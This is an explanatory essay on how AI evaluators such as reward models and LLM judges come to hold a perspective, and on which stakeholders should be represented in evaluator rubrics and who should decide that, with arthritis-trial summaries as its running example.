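# Whose perspectives an AI evaluator should represent, and who decides

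## How an AI evaluator comes to hold a perspective

An AI evaluator is a system that scores or ranks the outputs of an AI model. Developers use evaluators to train and test models, largely because automatic grading is cheaper than human grading and covers far more answers, as Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues note in *LLJ Cards* (2026), a guide to documenting such systems. To score one answer above another, an evaluator must apply some view of what a good answer is. A *perspective* is what a person or organisation with a stake in the outputs knows, wants, and counts as good or harmful in them.

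An evaluator of AI-written summaries of medical studies is a convenient example because readers want different things from the same summary. A clinician may look for the size of an effect, a researcher for a fair account of the method, and a patient mostly for what the treatment would do to daily life. Chehbouni and colleagues repeat an older argument that a summary's usefulness depends on who it is for, what they will use it for, and when. They also observe that work on automatic judges of summaries rarely makes clear the kind of summary or its purpose.

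### What the scores do

A *reward model* is a language model that developers have adapted to put out a single number for each answer. It learns from comparisons. Somebody reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, and training adjusts the reward model until the picked answers tend to get the higher numbers. The standard formula, called Bradley–Terry, turns the gap between two numbers into a probability:

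P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal numbers give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%.

An *LLM judge* is a language model with instructions to grade. It receives the question, one or more answers and usually some criteria, and returns a score or a choice. The criteria often take the form of a *rubric*, a written list of what to score. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, set out how a rubric becomes a reward. The judge gives answer y to question x a separate score s on each criterion c, each criterion carries a weight w, and the reward is the weighted sum:

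r(x, y) = w₁·s(c₁, x, y) + w₂·s(c₂, x, y) + … + w_K·s(c_K, x, y)

The criteria for a medical summary might be whether it gives the size of the effect, names the side effects and explains technical terms. Somebody has to choose these criteria and their weights, even if that means accepting equal weights.

In training, the model writes answers, the evaluator scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point. In the idealised result given by Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, an answer's new probability is its old probability times e^(β·r), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Here r is the answer's score, and β sets how strongly scores affect the probabilities. If β is 1 and two answers started out equally likely, an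 answer that scores one point higher becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the other.

Actual training only approximates this, and the gains can be modest. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, using expert-curated yes/no criteria as the reward, about seven per prompt. On 81 validation prompts, the mean score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30. These gains are probably slightly overstated, because the paper used the same prompts to choose which version of the model to keep. The answers also became a third shorter. This kind of training doesn't reward anything the experts left out of their criteria.

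Testing does not change the model. The score determines whether a model passes, which of two versions a company ships, or which model ranks first.

### Where the perspective comes from

The most obvious source of an AI evaluator's perspective is the people who rank answers. If 60 out of 100 of them prefer answer A, the Bradley–Terry gap that best fits those votes is about 0.4 points in A's favour. That number doesn't show who the other 40 were, or whether most of them were patients. But it matters who ranks the answers. Chehbouni and colleagues cite one project in which annotators who knew about gang-related activity disagreed strongly with annotators who did not, and other work in which preference datasets leaned towards Western and majority views.

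The people who write an evaluator's rubric have more direct control over its perspective. *PReMISE* (2026), a framework for auditing judges that work from rubrics, treats one judge model with two different rubrics as two evaluators, because changing the rubric changes what the judge measures. If only clinicians write the rubric for medical summaries, it will probably include confidence intervals but may leave out how tired the drug makes people. Chehbouni and colleagues want developers to state in writing whose values their criteria embed.

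A developer can also write a role into the judge's prompt. The prompts in *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small language models as judges, include a "highly critical academic reviewer" who should lower the score when uncertain and a "supportive teacher" who should reward effort and give partial credit. Other systems derive the roles from documents, so whoever picks the documents has a large say in the perspective. *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025) describes one such system, MAJ-Eval, which builds personas from texts in the relevant field and groups them by type of stakeholder. Each group debates, and another model then combines the groups' feedback into scores. Naming a role changes the judgements, but it's much less clear that it makes them more faithful to anyone. *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (2026) reports that giving personas to judges of search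 results did not uniformly improve their agreement with human judgements. For one small model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, agreement mostly got worse.

The influence of the judge model's own training is harder to see. Christian and colleagues studied ten leading reward models that developers had built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma language models. Their method scores every word or word fragment in a model's vocabulary as a possible answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work, they had found that one developer's Gemma-based reward model ranked variations of "Love" highest, while the same developer's Llama-based model, trained on the same preference data, ranked "Freedom" highest. They then trained pairs of reward models that were identical except for the base model. The gap narrowed over roughly the first third of training and then persisted. Shrinking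 it substantially took something like 100,000 preference pairs or more. One-word answers are very different from medical summaries, and the models they trained were small, but the experiment isolates the base model as a cause because both models in each pair learned from the same choices by the same rankers.

Developers usually check a judge against reference ratings, and the choice of raters introduces a perspective. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) uses a panel of LLM judges to test health assistants that talk with patients. The panel's scores were within one level of licensed clinicians' scores from 79% of the time for clinical safety to 93% for conversational quality, which is similar to the agreement among clinicians. This is good evidence that the panel agrees with clinicians, but patients might rate conversational quality differently, and this check would not detect that.

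Reference labels can also change how much weight a judge gives to different qualities. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 LLM judges compare pairs of answers on each of 87 qualities, such as clarity and level of detail, then fitted new weights on those qualities to match a set of reference labels. Average agreement with the labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and every judge improved. But the labels conflict across datasets, with wordier answers tending to win in one and lose in another.

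### Judges with no named role

The same study suggests that leaving roles out of the prompt does not make an evaluator neutral. When two judges picked different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the comparisons of individual qualities. In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two answers about home workouts, although all 19 found the same answer more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict on insight found the other answer more insightful. The judges differed in how much weight they gave each quality. Cao and colleagues estimated these weights for each judge and found that they were stable when refitted on different halves of the data but differed a good deal from judge to judge. Gemma-3-27B, for instance, put more weight on empathy than on correctness.

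Factual accuracy is an important exception to the judges' agreement on qualities. When judges picked different winners, they agreed on accuracy only 64% of the time, which is a concern for medical summaries. Still, a judge has to trade off several qualities to reach one verdict, and no particular trade-off is neutral. If the developer doesn't name a role for the judge, the model's training determines the trade-off.

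### Three things "representing" can mean

Representing patients in an evaluator can mean predicting the ratings they would give, defending their interests whatever ratings they give, or supplying what they know and other people don't. A reward model that learns from patients' choices predicts their ratings more or less by construction, but it doesn't necessarily defend their interests or supply their knowledge.

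An experiment on plain-language summaries of medical research shows that predicting readers' ratings can differ from defending their interests. In *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025) took 50 scientific abstracts, each with a human-written lay summary, and had GPT-4 write six further versions of each. They recruited 150 American readers without medical training, who rated the summaries from 1 to 5 on qualities such as simplicity and coherence and answered multiple-choice questions about the content. The human and machine summaries received similar ratings, but readers of the human-written ones answered significantly more questions correctly. An evaluator that predicted these readers' ratings perfectly would have scored the two kinds of summary about equally, while one that defended their interest in understanding the study would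 have preferred the human-written summaries.

For each of the five qualities, higher ratings went with better answers, so the ratings carried some information about comprehension. But they didn't reflect the difference between the two kinds of author.

Neither measure drew on what readers themselves could have contributed. Another language model drafted the comprehension questions, which covered each study's motivation, methods and main results. A summary could score perfectly on both measures and still leave out the answer to a patient's question. In *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), 50 lay participants each asked a chatbot at least three questions about an abstract, and the system then wrote a summary around those questions. Participants understood these summaries better than expert-written ones and rated them higher, so the earlier result does not apply to AI summaries in general.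 The expert-written summaries always came first, however, so practice may explain some of the gain. *ReLay* also found that personalisation can work against readers' interests by reinforcing their biases and introducing false statements.

### Two traditions that ask who must be consulted

Requirements engineering is the branch of software engineering in which people work out and record what a system should do and for whom. Glinz and Wieringa (2007), in *Stakeholders in Requirements Engineering*, define a stakeholder as a person or organisation that influences a system's requirements or is affected by the system, and they put identifying stakeholders before every other activity. The field adopted the word "stakeholder" in the 1990s, when "client", "customer" and "user" seemed too narrow. Their roles include users, operators, developers, funders, regulators and "negative stakeholders", meaning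 people the system leaves worse off. They rank these roles by the risk of ignoring each one, but this is mostly risk to the project. A role is critical if neglecting it might kill the project or make the system useless. A patient who is badly served by a summary, but whose complaint never reaches the developer, could rank quite low.

Participatory design gives the people who will live with a system a part in designing it, rather than only asking them what they need. It developed in Scandinavia in the 1970s, where trade unions and researchers worked together on the computer systems then entering workplaces. A similar approach in medicine is OMERACT, an international effort to agree on what arthritis trials should measure. The early standard sets of measures missed several things that mattered to patients, including fatigue, which patients with rheumatoid arthritis rank second only to pain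 as their most bothersome symptom, according to *Psychometric properties of the single-item measure, severity of worst tiredness*. Clinicians were unlikely to correct this by themselves. *Which patient-reported outcomes do rheumatology patients find important to track digitally?* cites a survey in which patients considered fatigue very important but providers largely overlooked it, perhaps because they could do less about it. *What have we learned from a decade of patient involvement in OMERACT*, which draws partly on its authors' own experience of the effort, credits patients' involvement for the fact that fatigue is now in the standard set for rheumatoid arthritis and widely measured in trials.

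### How one missing role can reverse a result

Suppose an AI model has written two summaries of an arthritis drug trial. Summary A is dense and exact but leaves out the results on fatigue. Summary B includes them, and uses plainer words and fewer statistics. The scores below, out of 10, are invented.

| | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 9 | 7 |
| Researcher | 8 | 7 |
| Mean of these two | 8.50 | 7.00 |
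| Patient | 2 | 8 |
| Mean of all three | 6.33 | 7.33 |

A wins with two roles, but B wins when the patient is added, even though the clinician's and researcher's scores stay the same. (Using the plain mean is itself a decision to give each role equal weight.) A leads by three points in total across the first two roles, so a third role reverses the result only if it prefers B by more than three. This patient prefers B by six, whereas one who preferred B by two would have left A ahead.

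In training, the reversal would push the model toward the other summary. Under the idealised formula, with β at 1 and both summaries equally likely at the start, training with the two-role evaluator would make A about 4.5 times as likely as B, while training with the three-role evaluator would make B 2.7 times as likely as A. A developer couldn't tell from the figures 8.50 and 7.00 that a role was missing.

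Experts and patients may well rate the same answers very differently, though the evidence is thin. In *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026), physician-written answers have a perfect 5.00 from experts but average only 2.1 to 2.5 from patients. However, the two groups rated different qualities, and the experts' scores do not vary at all, so the 5.00 looks more like a fixed baseline than a measurement.

Evaluations that rely on experts alone are easy to find. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), expert reviewers scored the summaries against a rubric and rated the human-written ones slightly higher. In an earlier study, *Summarizing, Simplifying, and Synthesizing Medical Evidence Using GPT-3 (with Varying Success)* (2023), the researchers considered patients only indirectly, by asking the domain experts they had hired whether a lay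 patient would understand the text.

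## Who has a claim to be represented

Whether an evaluation should represent patients depends on how its scores will be used. If a hospital's researchers use the scores to choose a model for sifting papers, patients have little at stake. They have much more at stake if the scores are used to train a model whose summaries doctors read before prescribing, and if the summaries go into a public app, patients will read them too. So a developer should start by writing down which model the scores will train or select, who will read its outputs, and what those readers will do with them.

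Miller makes a similar argument about states in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*. He thinks one cannot settle who belongs to the deciding body without also settling where and to whom its decisions apply, and which issues it may decide. This is harder for evaluators because they can be reused. If a developer builds a reward model for clinicians' summaries and later uses it to train a patient-facing app, the people with a claim to be represented change even though the evaluator has not.

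### Grounds for a claim

Suppose a hospital group buys the model. Its doctors read the summaries of arthritis drug trials before they prescribe, and some patients read them too. At least five grounds could support a person's claim to a place on the role list, the set of positions from which the evaluator judges.

| Ground | Who qualifies | Who does not |
|---|---|---|
| Using the outputs | Doctors and patients who read the summaries | A patient whose doctor reads them for her |
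| Being affected by the outputs | That patient, other patients, relatives who care for them | A statistician with no connection to arthritis |
| Having relevant knowledge | The statistician, rheumatologists, long-term patients | A newly diagnosed patient |
| Having a legal right | A regulator with power over the product, anyone with a contractual say | Most patients, unless a law gives them a say |
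| Paying for the system | The hospital group, the developer's investors | Nearly everyone who takes the drugs |

The patient whose doctor reads the summary is an *affected non-user*, someone who bears the consequences of a system without using it. MIT's *Affected Stakeholder*, an entry in a catalogue of actors around AI, limits the term to entities that AI decisions or outputs affect indirectly, and lists them separately from users.

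Knowledge is a different kind of ground for representation from the others. The statistician isn't harmed if the developer never consults her, although the evaluator may be worse for it. The newly diagnosed patient may know almost nothing about trials and still have a strong claim. Representing the statistician therefore means drawing on what she knows, while representing the patient means building an evaluator that protects her interests.

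Payment is probably the weakest reason to include someone on the list. The hospital group does pay, but it can already get what it wants by threatening not to renew the contract.

### Ranking people by their effect on the project

No developer can consult everybody, so requirements engineers rank the claims. Glinz and Wieringa describe a ranking of roles by the risk of neglecting them. Below "critical", a role is "major" if neglecting it would significantly harm the system and "minor" if the effect would be marginal. The hospital group is critical, and its doctors probably are too, because the group will cancel if the doctors stop reading the summaries. Patients who read the summaries might be major, since their complaints reach the hospital. The patient who only takes the prescription ranks as minor, because nobody is likely to trace a poor choice of drug back to a summary.

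In 1997, Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood proposed a better-known test for managers, based on a stakeholder's power to influence the organisation, the legitimacy of the claim, and its urgency. The more of these attributes managers see in a stakeholder, the greater that stakeholder's *salience*, meaning the priority managers give the claim. The hospital group has all three when its contract is up for renewal. Patients on the wrong drug have legitimacy and urgency but no power. The three researchers called such stakeholders "dependent" because they need somebody powerful to take up their case. *Stakeholder Identification and Salience After 20 Years* (Wood, Mitchell and colleagues, 2018) surveys the literature that followed.

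Both tests favour people who can already make themselves heard, who are often not the people with the most to lose. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) summarises an argument that the philosopher Thomas Christiano takes from Marx, that the party with more at stake in a bargain typically has less power because having more at stake partly means having worse alternatives. The hospital can buy another model, but the patient can't easily find out what her doctor reads, let alone change it.

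The tests are still sound advice for a project manager, since an evaluator can't protect patients if no hospital will pay for it. But they identify only the people whose neglect would endanger the project, and that doesn't make it acceptable to ignore everyone else. One fix would be to keep Glinz and Wieringa's three levels but measure the risk to the neglected person instead of the risk to the project. The patient with the prescription could then move from minor to critical, since a misleading summary might keep her for years on a drug that exhausts her.

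### Including everyone affected

Many democratic theorists start from the *all-affected principle*, which says that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray trace the idea to a maxim in the Codex of Justinian, "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". The political scientist Robert Dahl thought the principle was very likely the best general principle of inclusion available, but he pointed out its awkward implications. The electorate might have to change with every decision, people with more at stake might deserve more votes, and Latin Americans would seem to have a claim to vote in US elections.

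Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the principle reaches even further. *Democratically Binding* (Goodin 2011) restates his conclusion that the vote should go to everyone whose interests would probably be affected by "any possible outcome of any possible agenda". A narrower reading is circular, because whom a decision affects depends on the options and on which one wins, and both depend on who is deciding. For example, a panel of clinicians might choose whether effect size should count for 40% or 50% of a summary's score. Patients with fatigue would hardly care which. They are affected because the clinicians, who drew up the options, never included fatigue.

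For states, Goodin concludes that in an ideal world everyone would vote on everything. Applied to the arthritis evaluator, his view would include anyone who might ever develop the disease, their relatives, people whose taxes or premiums fund treatment, and patients with other illnesses who compete for the same doctors. This last group can be seriously affected. Fung and Gray report that in Botswana, about $100 million from the Gates Foundation for AIDS treatment and care reduced AIDS deaths, while infant and maternal mortality rose. Some critics think the programme's higher pay drew health workers away from primary care.

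Including raters with no stake in the outcome can weaken a reward model's training signal, even if they choose at random. Goodin considers it harmless to include too many people, because those with no interest at stake would vote at random and make no difference to the outcome. But suppose 60% of affected raters prefer summary A to summary B, which gives A a Bradley–Terry lead of about 0.4 points. Adding an equal number of raters who choose at random reduces A's share to 55% and its lead to about 0.2. A still wins, but the training signal is half as strong. Raters with nothing at stake are also unlikely to choose at random. They may prefer the livelier summary, and Goodin concedes in a footnote that non-random votes from unaffected people would be a cause for concern.

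Taken literally, the principle gives a list that nobody could use. But Goodin's version is about affected interests, which are far fewer than affected people. A hundred thousand patients who want to know about fatigue could share one role, if their interests really are alike. Influence can also take weaker forms than a vote. Fung and Gray include a duty on decision-makers to review how their decisions affect people, which a developer could adopt for distant effects such as a shift in demand for appointments. They also describe a modest use of the principle as a "tripwire". If a decision harms someone's important interests and that person has no way to influence it, there is reason to investigate, even if the remedy turns out not to be a vote.

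### Including only those subject to the decision

The main rival is the *all-subjected principle*. Valentini (2024) defines it in *Who Should Decide?* as giving a say to all and only those subjected to a decision. The usual argument for it is that governments can force people to obey and therefore owe those people a say.

Under this principle, very few people have a claim to be represented in the arthritis evaluator. If a regulator made a minimum score a condition of sale, developers would be subject to the evaluator. A doctor might be too, if her hospital ordered her to follow the summaries. The patient who takes the drug doesn't have to obey anybody's score, so she would have no claim. Andrić (2020), in *Is the All-Subjected Principle Extensionally Adequate?*, notes that the literature contains many versions of the principle, and a loose enough version might include her. But looser versions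 are harder to distinguish from the all-affected principle. It seems more natural to treat the all-subjected principle as a principle about law and apply it to an evaluator only where the scores have legal force.

*Who Should Decide?* concludes that neither principle fits every case. Fung and Gray describe Valentini's own example, the Brexit referendum, in which she could not vote because she was not a citizen. She believes that contributing to the cooperative arrangements that sustain the country entitled her to some influence, and that being affected was not enough by itself. Contribution would add a sixth ground to the table. On this view, the people who enrolled in the arthritis trials would have a claim because they supplied the data that the summaries report, even if they never read a summary or take the drug again.

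### A say in proportion to the stake

Much of the difficulty so far comes from treating a claim as all or nothing. In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) propose that power over a decision should be proportional to each person's stake in it, so people with no stake get none. They argue that where stakes are plainly unequal, equal power is disrespectful because it subjects people with a lot to lose to the will of people who are barely affected.

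*The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) gives an example with three people and three proposals. Each proposal matters enormously to one person, who supports it, and slightly to the other two, who oppose it. All three proposals fail by two to one if votes are equal, but pass if votes are weighted by stake.

A rubric could have this problem. Suppose the patient wants a criterion on fatigue, the clinician wants one on dosing, and the researcher wants one on how the trial assigned people to treatments, and each would mildly prefer to leave out the other two. If their votes count equally, each criterion loses two to one and the rubric is empty. If votes are weighted by stake, and each person has a stake of 5 in their own criterion and 1 in each of the others, every criterion passes by 5 to 2.

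Brighouse and Fleurbaey also prove a theorem in favour of stake-weighting. Let Iᵢ(x) be how well option x serves person i's interests. In the simplest version, person i's vote between x and y has the weight |Iᵢ(x) − Iᵢ(y)|, the size of what that person stands to gain or lose. If everyone votes for their own interests, then:

weighted votes for x − weighted votes for y = Σᵢ Iᵢ(x) − Σᵢ Iᵢ(y)

The option with the greater total benefit therefore always wins. The full theorem first applies a concave function to each person's interests, so that gains to worse-off people can count for more.

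The proof assumes the stakes are known, but measuring them is the hard part. Angell and Huseby would need to know how many of a person's interests the decision affects, how important those interests are to that person, and how much the decision affects them. Asking people how much they care is not enough, since Brighouse and Fleurbaey hold that strong feelings alone do not entitle anyone to extra power.

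Giving people influence according to their stakes could favor those with the most money involved, such as a drug maker that may gain or lose a fortune depending on how summaries describe its trial. Brighouse and Fleurbaey respond by defining stakes in terms of human flourishing, which they distinguish from narrow financial interests. Angell and Huseby argue that a small group of poor people who would lose a site important to their traditional way of life could outweigh a billionaire's investment. They accept, however, that some rich people would still have more influence than some poor people.

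Angell and Huseby reject an alternative from Goodin and Ana Tanasoca, who would give everyone the same total voting power to spread over the decisions that affect them. If a rubric used this scheme, each role would get 100 points to divide among the criteria. The developer would not have to measure anyone's stake, but a patient whose health depends on the summaries would get no more points than a researcher who finds them handy.

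### Ulrich's twelve questions

Somebody still has to judge what counts as a stake. Werner Ulrich, a social scientist and philosopher, calls decisions about who and what is relevant to a system *boundary judgements*. He argues that facts alone cannot settle them, because the choice of boundary determines which facts seem relevant. In the 1980s he developed *critical systems heuristics*, a set of twelve questions for making such judgements explicit. His *A Brief Introduction to Critical Systems Heuristics (CSH)* (2005) arranges the questions in four groups, each covering a kind of stakeholder, that stakeholder's main concern, and a difficulty that tends to arise.

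| Source of | Stakeholder | Concern | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | 1. Who benefits? | 2. What is the purpose? | 3. What is the measure of improvement? |
| Power | 4. Who can change that measure? | 5. What does the decision-maker control? | 6. What lies outside the decision-maker's control? |
| Knowledge | 7. Who counts as an expert? | 8. What counts as relevant knowledge? | 9. What is supposed to guarantee success? |
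| Legitimacy | 10. Who speaks for those affected but not involved? | 11. What frees them from the premises and promises of those involved? | 12. Whose worldview prevails, and how are rival views reconciled? |

People ask each question twice, about what *is* the case and about what *ought* to be. Ulrich (2022), in *Assessing assumptions about boundaries with critical systems heuristics*, observes that the two answers often differ and that the differences point to unresolved boundary issues.

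The developer of the arthritis evaluator might answer the first question by saying that the hospital group benefits, because its doctors save time. Arguably the patients those doctors treat ought to be the main beneficiaries. On the third question, the measure of improvement is agreement with clinicians' ratings, but perhaps it ought to be whether readers understand the trial. In their experiment on lay summaries, Guo and colleagues found that how well readers understand a text is different from how highly they rate it. The current answer to the fourth question is easy to give, since it is the product team, but who it ought to be is contested and depends on who should have authority over the list.

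If relevant knowledge includes how a drug affects patients' everyday lives, then long-term patients are experts, and this developer has hired none. The developer may offer agreement among clinicians as a guarantee of success, but clinicians can all overlook the same thing, as they long did with fatigue.

In the tenth question, Ulrich asks who acts as *witness* to the interests of people who are affected but not involved, such as the patient whose doctor reads the summary for her. This developer has no such witness, and perhaps a patient organisation should act as one. The eleventh question makes the choice of organisation harder, because an organisation that depends on the drug maker for its funding, or that the developer picked because the organisation liked the product, might only repeat the assumptions of the people already involved.

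Ulrich also wants outsiders to use the questions against experts. His example is a plan to introduce new farming methods in a poor region of Guyana. Residents can ask whether the plan will serve only people with the means and skills to adopt the new methods, without having to dispute the specialists' forecasts. A patient who knows nothing about machine learning could similarly ask whose idea of a "clear" summary the evaluator uses. Ulrich believes that experts and lay people are equals when they argue about boundary judgements. This may be true within the argument, but it doesn't oblige the developer to answer.

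The questions do not produce a list of roles, and Ulrich denies that any method could identify the right boundaries. He leaves that choice to legitimate, democratic decision-making, and acknowledges that deciding which stakeholders to consult about the boundaries is itself a boundary judgement. The wording of the questions may also be an obstacle. A commenter on his 2022 article, who had studied the questions for a master's project, reported that interviewees appreciated their essence but found them wordy and inaccessible. Ulrich replied that short versions are enough for most people once they understand the intent. In *Critical Systems Heuristics*, Ulrich and Reynolds illustrate the method with two case studies from environmental planning and management, a very different setting from scoring medical summaries.

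### Those who cannot speak for themselves

Children get arthritis too, and a young child can't read or rate a summary. For such cases, Goodin proposes a guardian who knows what is in the child's interest and is willing to act on it. Parents usually meet both conditions, although he suspects that grandparents would be more disinterested. In the medical example, a parent might care most about preventing joint damage while the child mostly minds the injections, so a parent's ratings alone could miss the child's concern.

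Guardianship works much less well for people in the distant future. If everyone has two children, a person has 1,024 descendants in the tenth generation, roughly 300 years from now. (Goodin gives 256, which is the figure for eight generations, so the correct number strengthens his argument.) Nobody can be expected to feel a parent's concern for a thousand strangers, so Goodin would protect them through public policy, perhaps with a Commissioner for the Future to enforce specified duties. An evaluator might similarly use a fixed criterion, such as requiring every summary to state how long the trial followed its patients. This would help future long-term users of the drug without anyone having to guess how they would rate a summary.

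Tännsjö argues in *Future People, the All Affected Principle* that distant generations raise no problem for the all-affected principle. We cannot affect people who live several generations after us, he says, so the principle does not require giving them a say. This dispute matters little for a medical evaluator, which will probably be obsolete within a few years. Most of its future patients are alive now but have not yet been diagnosed.

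Ulrich's question about witnesses extends to non-human nature, but Alexander (2005), in *A Taxonomy of Stakeholders*, counts only humans as stakeholders in developing a system. He follows Pouloudi, who rejected treating human and non-human actors alike. But her discussion mainly concerns things like information systems, which have no welfare to harm, so the argument doesn't obviously apply to animals. Animals have at most a small stake in how an AI model summarises human drug trials. If the trials were of a veterinary drug for dogs, the dog would be the patient, and its interests could differ from those of both the owner who pays and the vet who prescribes.

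Many other people could speak for themselves if anyone reached them. Alexander mentions stakeholders whom a project cannot reach because of distance, contracts, barriers within organisations, or cost, but these obstacles don't weaken their claim to be represented.

### Those whose aims are hostile

Glinz and Wieringa count anyone who influences a system's requirements as a stakeholder, including people who want to abuse the system. A seller of fake arthritis cures might want summaries to exaggerate the risks of real drugs, and might flood a public rating page to get such summaries. The developer has to understand what the seller wants in order to block it, but this doesn't entitle the seller's view of a good summary to any weight in the score. Goodin, writing about the limits on democracy, argues that whatever reason we have for counting votes is also a compelling reason not to put genocide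 to a vote. Similar reasoning applies here, though much less is at stake. A developer who counts interests in order to protect the people a summary affects can't consistently count an interest in misleading them.

Some people may want the project to fail, such as a professional writer of lay summaries who is about to lose the work, or a patient group that thinks no AI should summarise trials. Neither wants readers to be misled, and both may notice faults that the system's supporters miss. Their claims depend on the decision being made. The writer's lost income gives her a claim to be heard on whether the hospital should buy the model, but no special claim over whether a summary should mention fatigue. Her experience of writing for patients might give her that claim.

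## Who should have the authority to set the list

The developer of the arthritis evaluator now knows of many people with some claim to be represented, and somebody has to turn those claims into a short list of roles. If a committee does it, the same question arises about who should have the authority to appoint the committee.

### Why a vote cannot settle it

Suppose three clinicians on the product team vote on whether to include a patient role, and reject it by two to one. Patients object that they had no vote. If three patients join and all vote in favour, the same proposal passes by four to two. Each result is a fair majority of the people who voted. A further vote could decide which group should have voted, but it would also need a list of voters.

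Asking each group to approve its own membership doesn't settle who should decide. A group of clinicians could vote that only clinicians should decide, a mixed group of clinicians and patients could vote that patients belong, and both decisions would have majority support. At least one decision about membership therefore has to be made without a vote.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, faced this problem in 2023 when it worked with a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, to have the public write principles for an AI model. *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's post about the project, lists choosing "the appropriate public" among the first questions the team faced. The team considered advertising on social media, asking its own contacts, and starting from groups such as Black in AI. It discussed the options internally and chose a representative sample of US adults.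 The choice was sensible, but no members of the public took part in making it.

Since the first choice can't be fully democratic, most proposals try to limit its influence. A developer can publish a provisional list and let people challenge it. This corrects some mistakes, but a patient who has never heard of the evaluator won't complain about it, and the developer may end up judging complaints against itself. Random selection stops the developer from picking friendly individuals, but somebody still has to define the pool and write the question. An outside reviewer can catch a self-serving list, but then it matters who appointed the reviewer. A public regulator's reviewer has authority that derives from elections, but those elections depend on borders and voting rules that nobody originally voted on.

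None of these ends the regress. But people tolerate arbitrary starting points in many institutions, as long as someone else can later overrule the first people to decide.

### The developer

In most cases the developer sets the list by building the evaluator. The two best-known written examples are OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Both shape what evaluators reward, though neither is a list of roles. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for training a model on written principles, a grader model picks which of two answers better fits a principle, so the principle works much like a rubric criterion.

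OpenAI describes its procedure in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Anyone at the company can propose a change, dozens of employees have written parts of the text, and a group from several departments gives final approval. OpenAI also says many changes began with public feedback.

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) says the text directly shapes the model's behaviour. The document itself, *Claude’s Constitution*, is "the final authority" on the company's vision for Claude. It credits people inside and outside Anthropic, along with several Claude models. The outside experts came from fields including law, psychology and philosophy, according to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*.

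Anthropic's societal impacts team also heard from nearly 81,000 Claude users in a study published in March 2026. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* states that the team's research feeds into changes to Claude's behaviour. But the study included only users, so the patient whose doctor reads the summary for her would not be among them unless she used Claude herself.

The best reason to let the developer decide is that it can then be held accountable for the decision. People can sue a developer or switch to a competitor, but they have no such recourse against a thousand survey participants. OpenAI makes the related point in its 2026 account that a published target helps people tell whether a behaviour is a bug or a feature. If a summariser omits fatigue and the developer's published criteria omit it too, patients know that the developer chose to leave it out. On this view, a company should consult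 the public as much as it likes, but it shouldn't be able to blame the public for its decision.

This works only if somebody can penalize a bad choice. The hospital group can do that by canceling its contract, but patients mostly have no comparable power. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, raises a deeper objection. It argues that under Claude's constitution Anthropic decides, and that the more thorough the document is, the more it seems to settle questions that should stay open to the public. Its example is the use of AI to pick bombing targets, which it would leave to legislatures and treaties. How a drug summary handles fatigue is a very different matter, and it would be odd to ask a legislature to rule on it. Still, criteria that affect millions of patients look more like public policy than product design.

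To contest a document, people must also be able to read it. Anthropic writes its constitution mainly for Claude and puts precision ahead of accessibility. In an article excerpted in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany argues that if the text is inaccessible to the public, Anthropic should have produced an accessible version. OpenAI, by contrast, names humans as the Model Spec's primary audience.

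### OpenAI's collective alignment study

OpenAI opens *Collective alignment* (August 2025), its report on a study of public views, by arguing that no single person or organisation should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. It had already run pilots with around 1,000 people, but said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) that these did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

For the new study, the company recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries. About a third lived in the US, and others in Mexico, South Africa, the Netherlands, India, Kenya, Japan and elsewhere. All had to be able to read English, though they could explain their choices in their own language.

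Participants judged answers to prompts that OpenAI had selected, rather than reviewing the Model Spec itself. Each saw between 5 and 20 prompts, with four possible answers to each. They ranked the answers, gave reasons, scored some ready-made criteria and could add their own, which OpenAI researchers later built into a set of rubrics called CoVal. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) explains that the prompts were synthetic and came from 12 parts of the Spec that OpenAI thought people could plausibly see as subjective, including fairness, empathy, erotica and political manipulation.

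To compare these rankings with the Spec, OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking, one of its reasoning models, rank the same answers according to the Spec. On average, people agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

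The 80% agreement is weaker evidence of public approval of the Spec than it may seem. Participants agreed with one model's interpretation of a document that leaves a lot open. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that interpretation, so some of the agreement may come from the model having already learned what people tend to like. Participants also could only disagree about the topics OpenAI presented to them.

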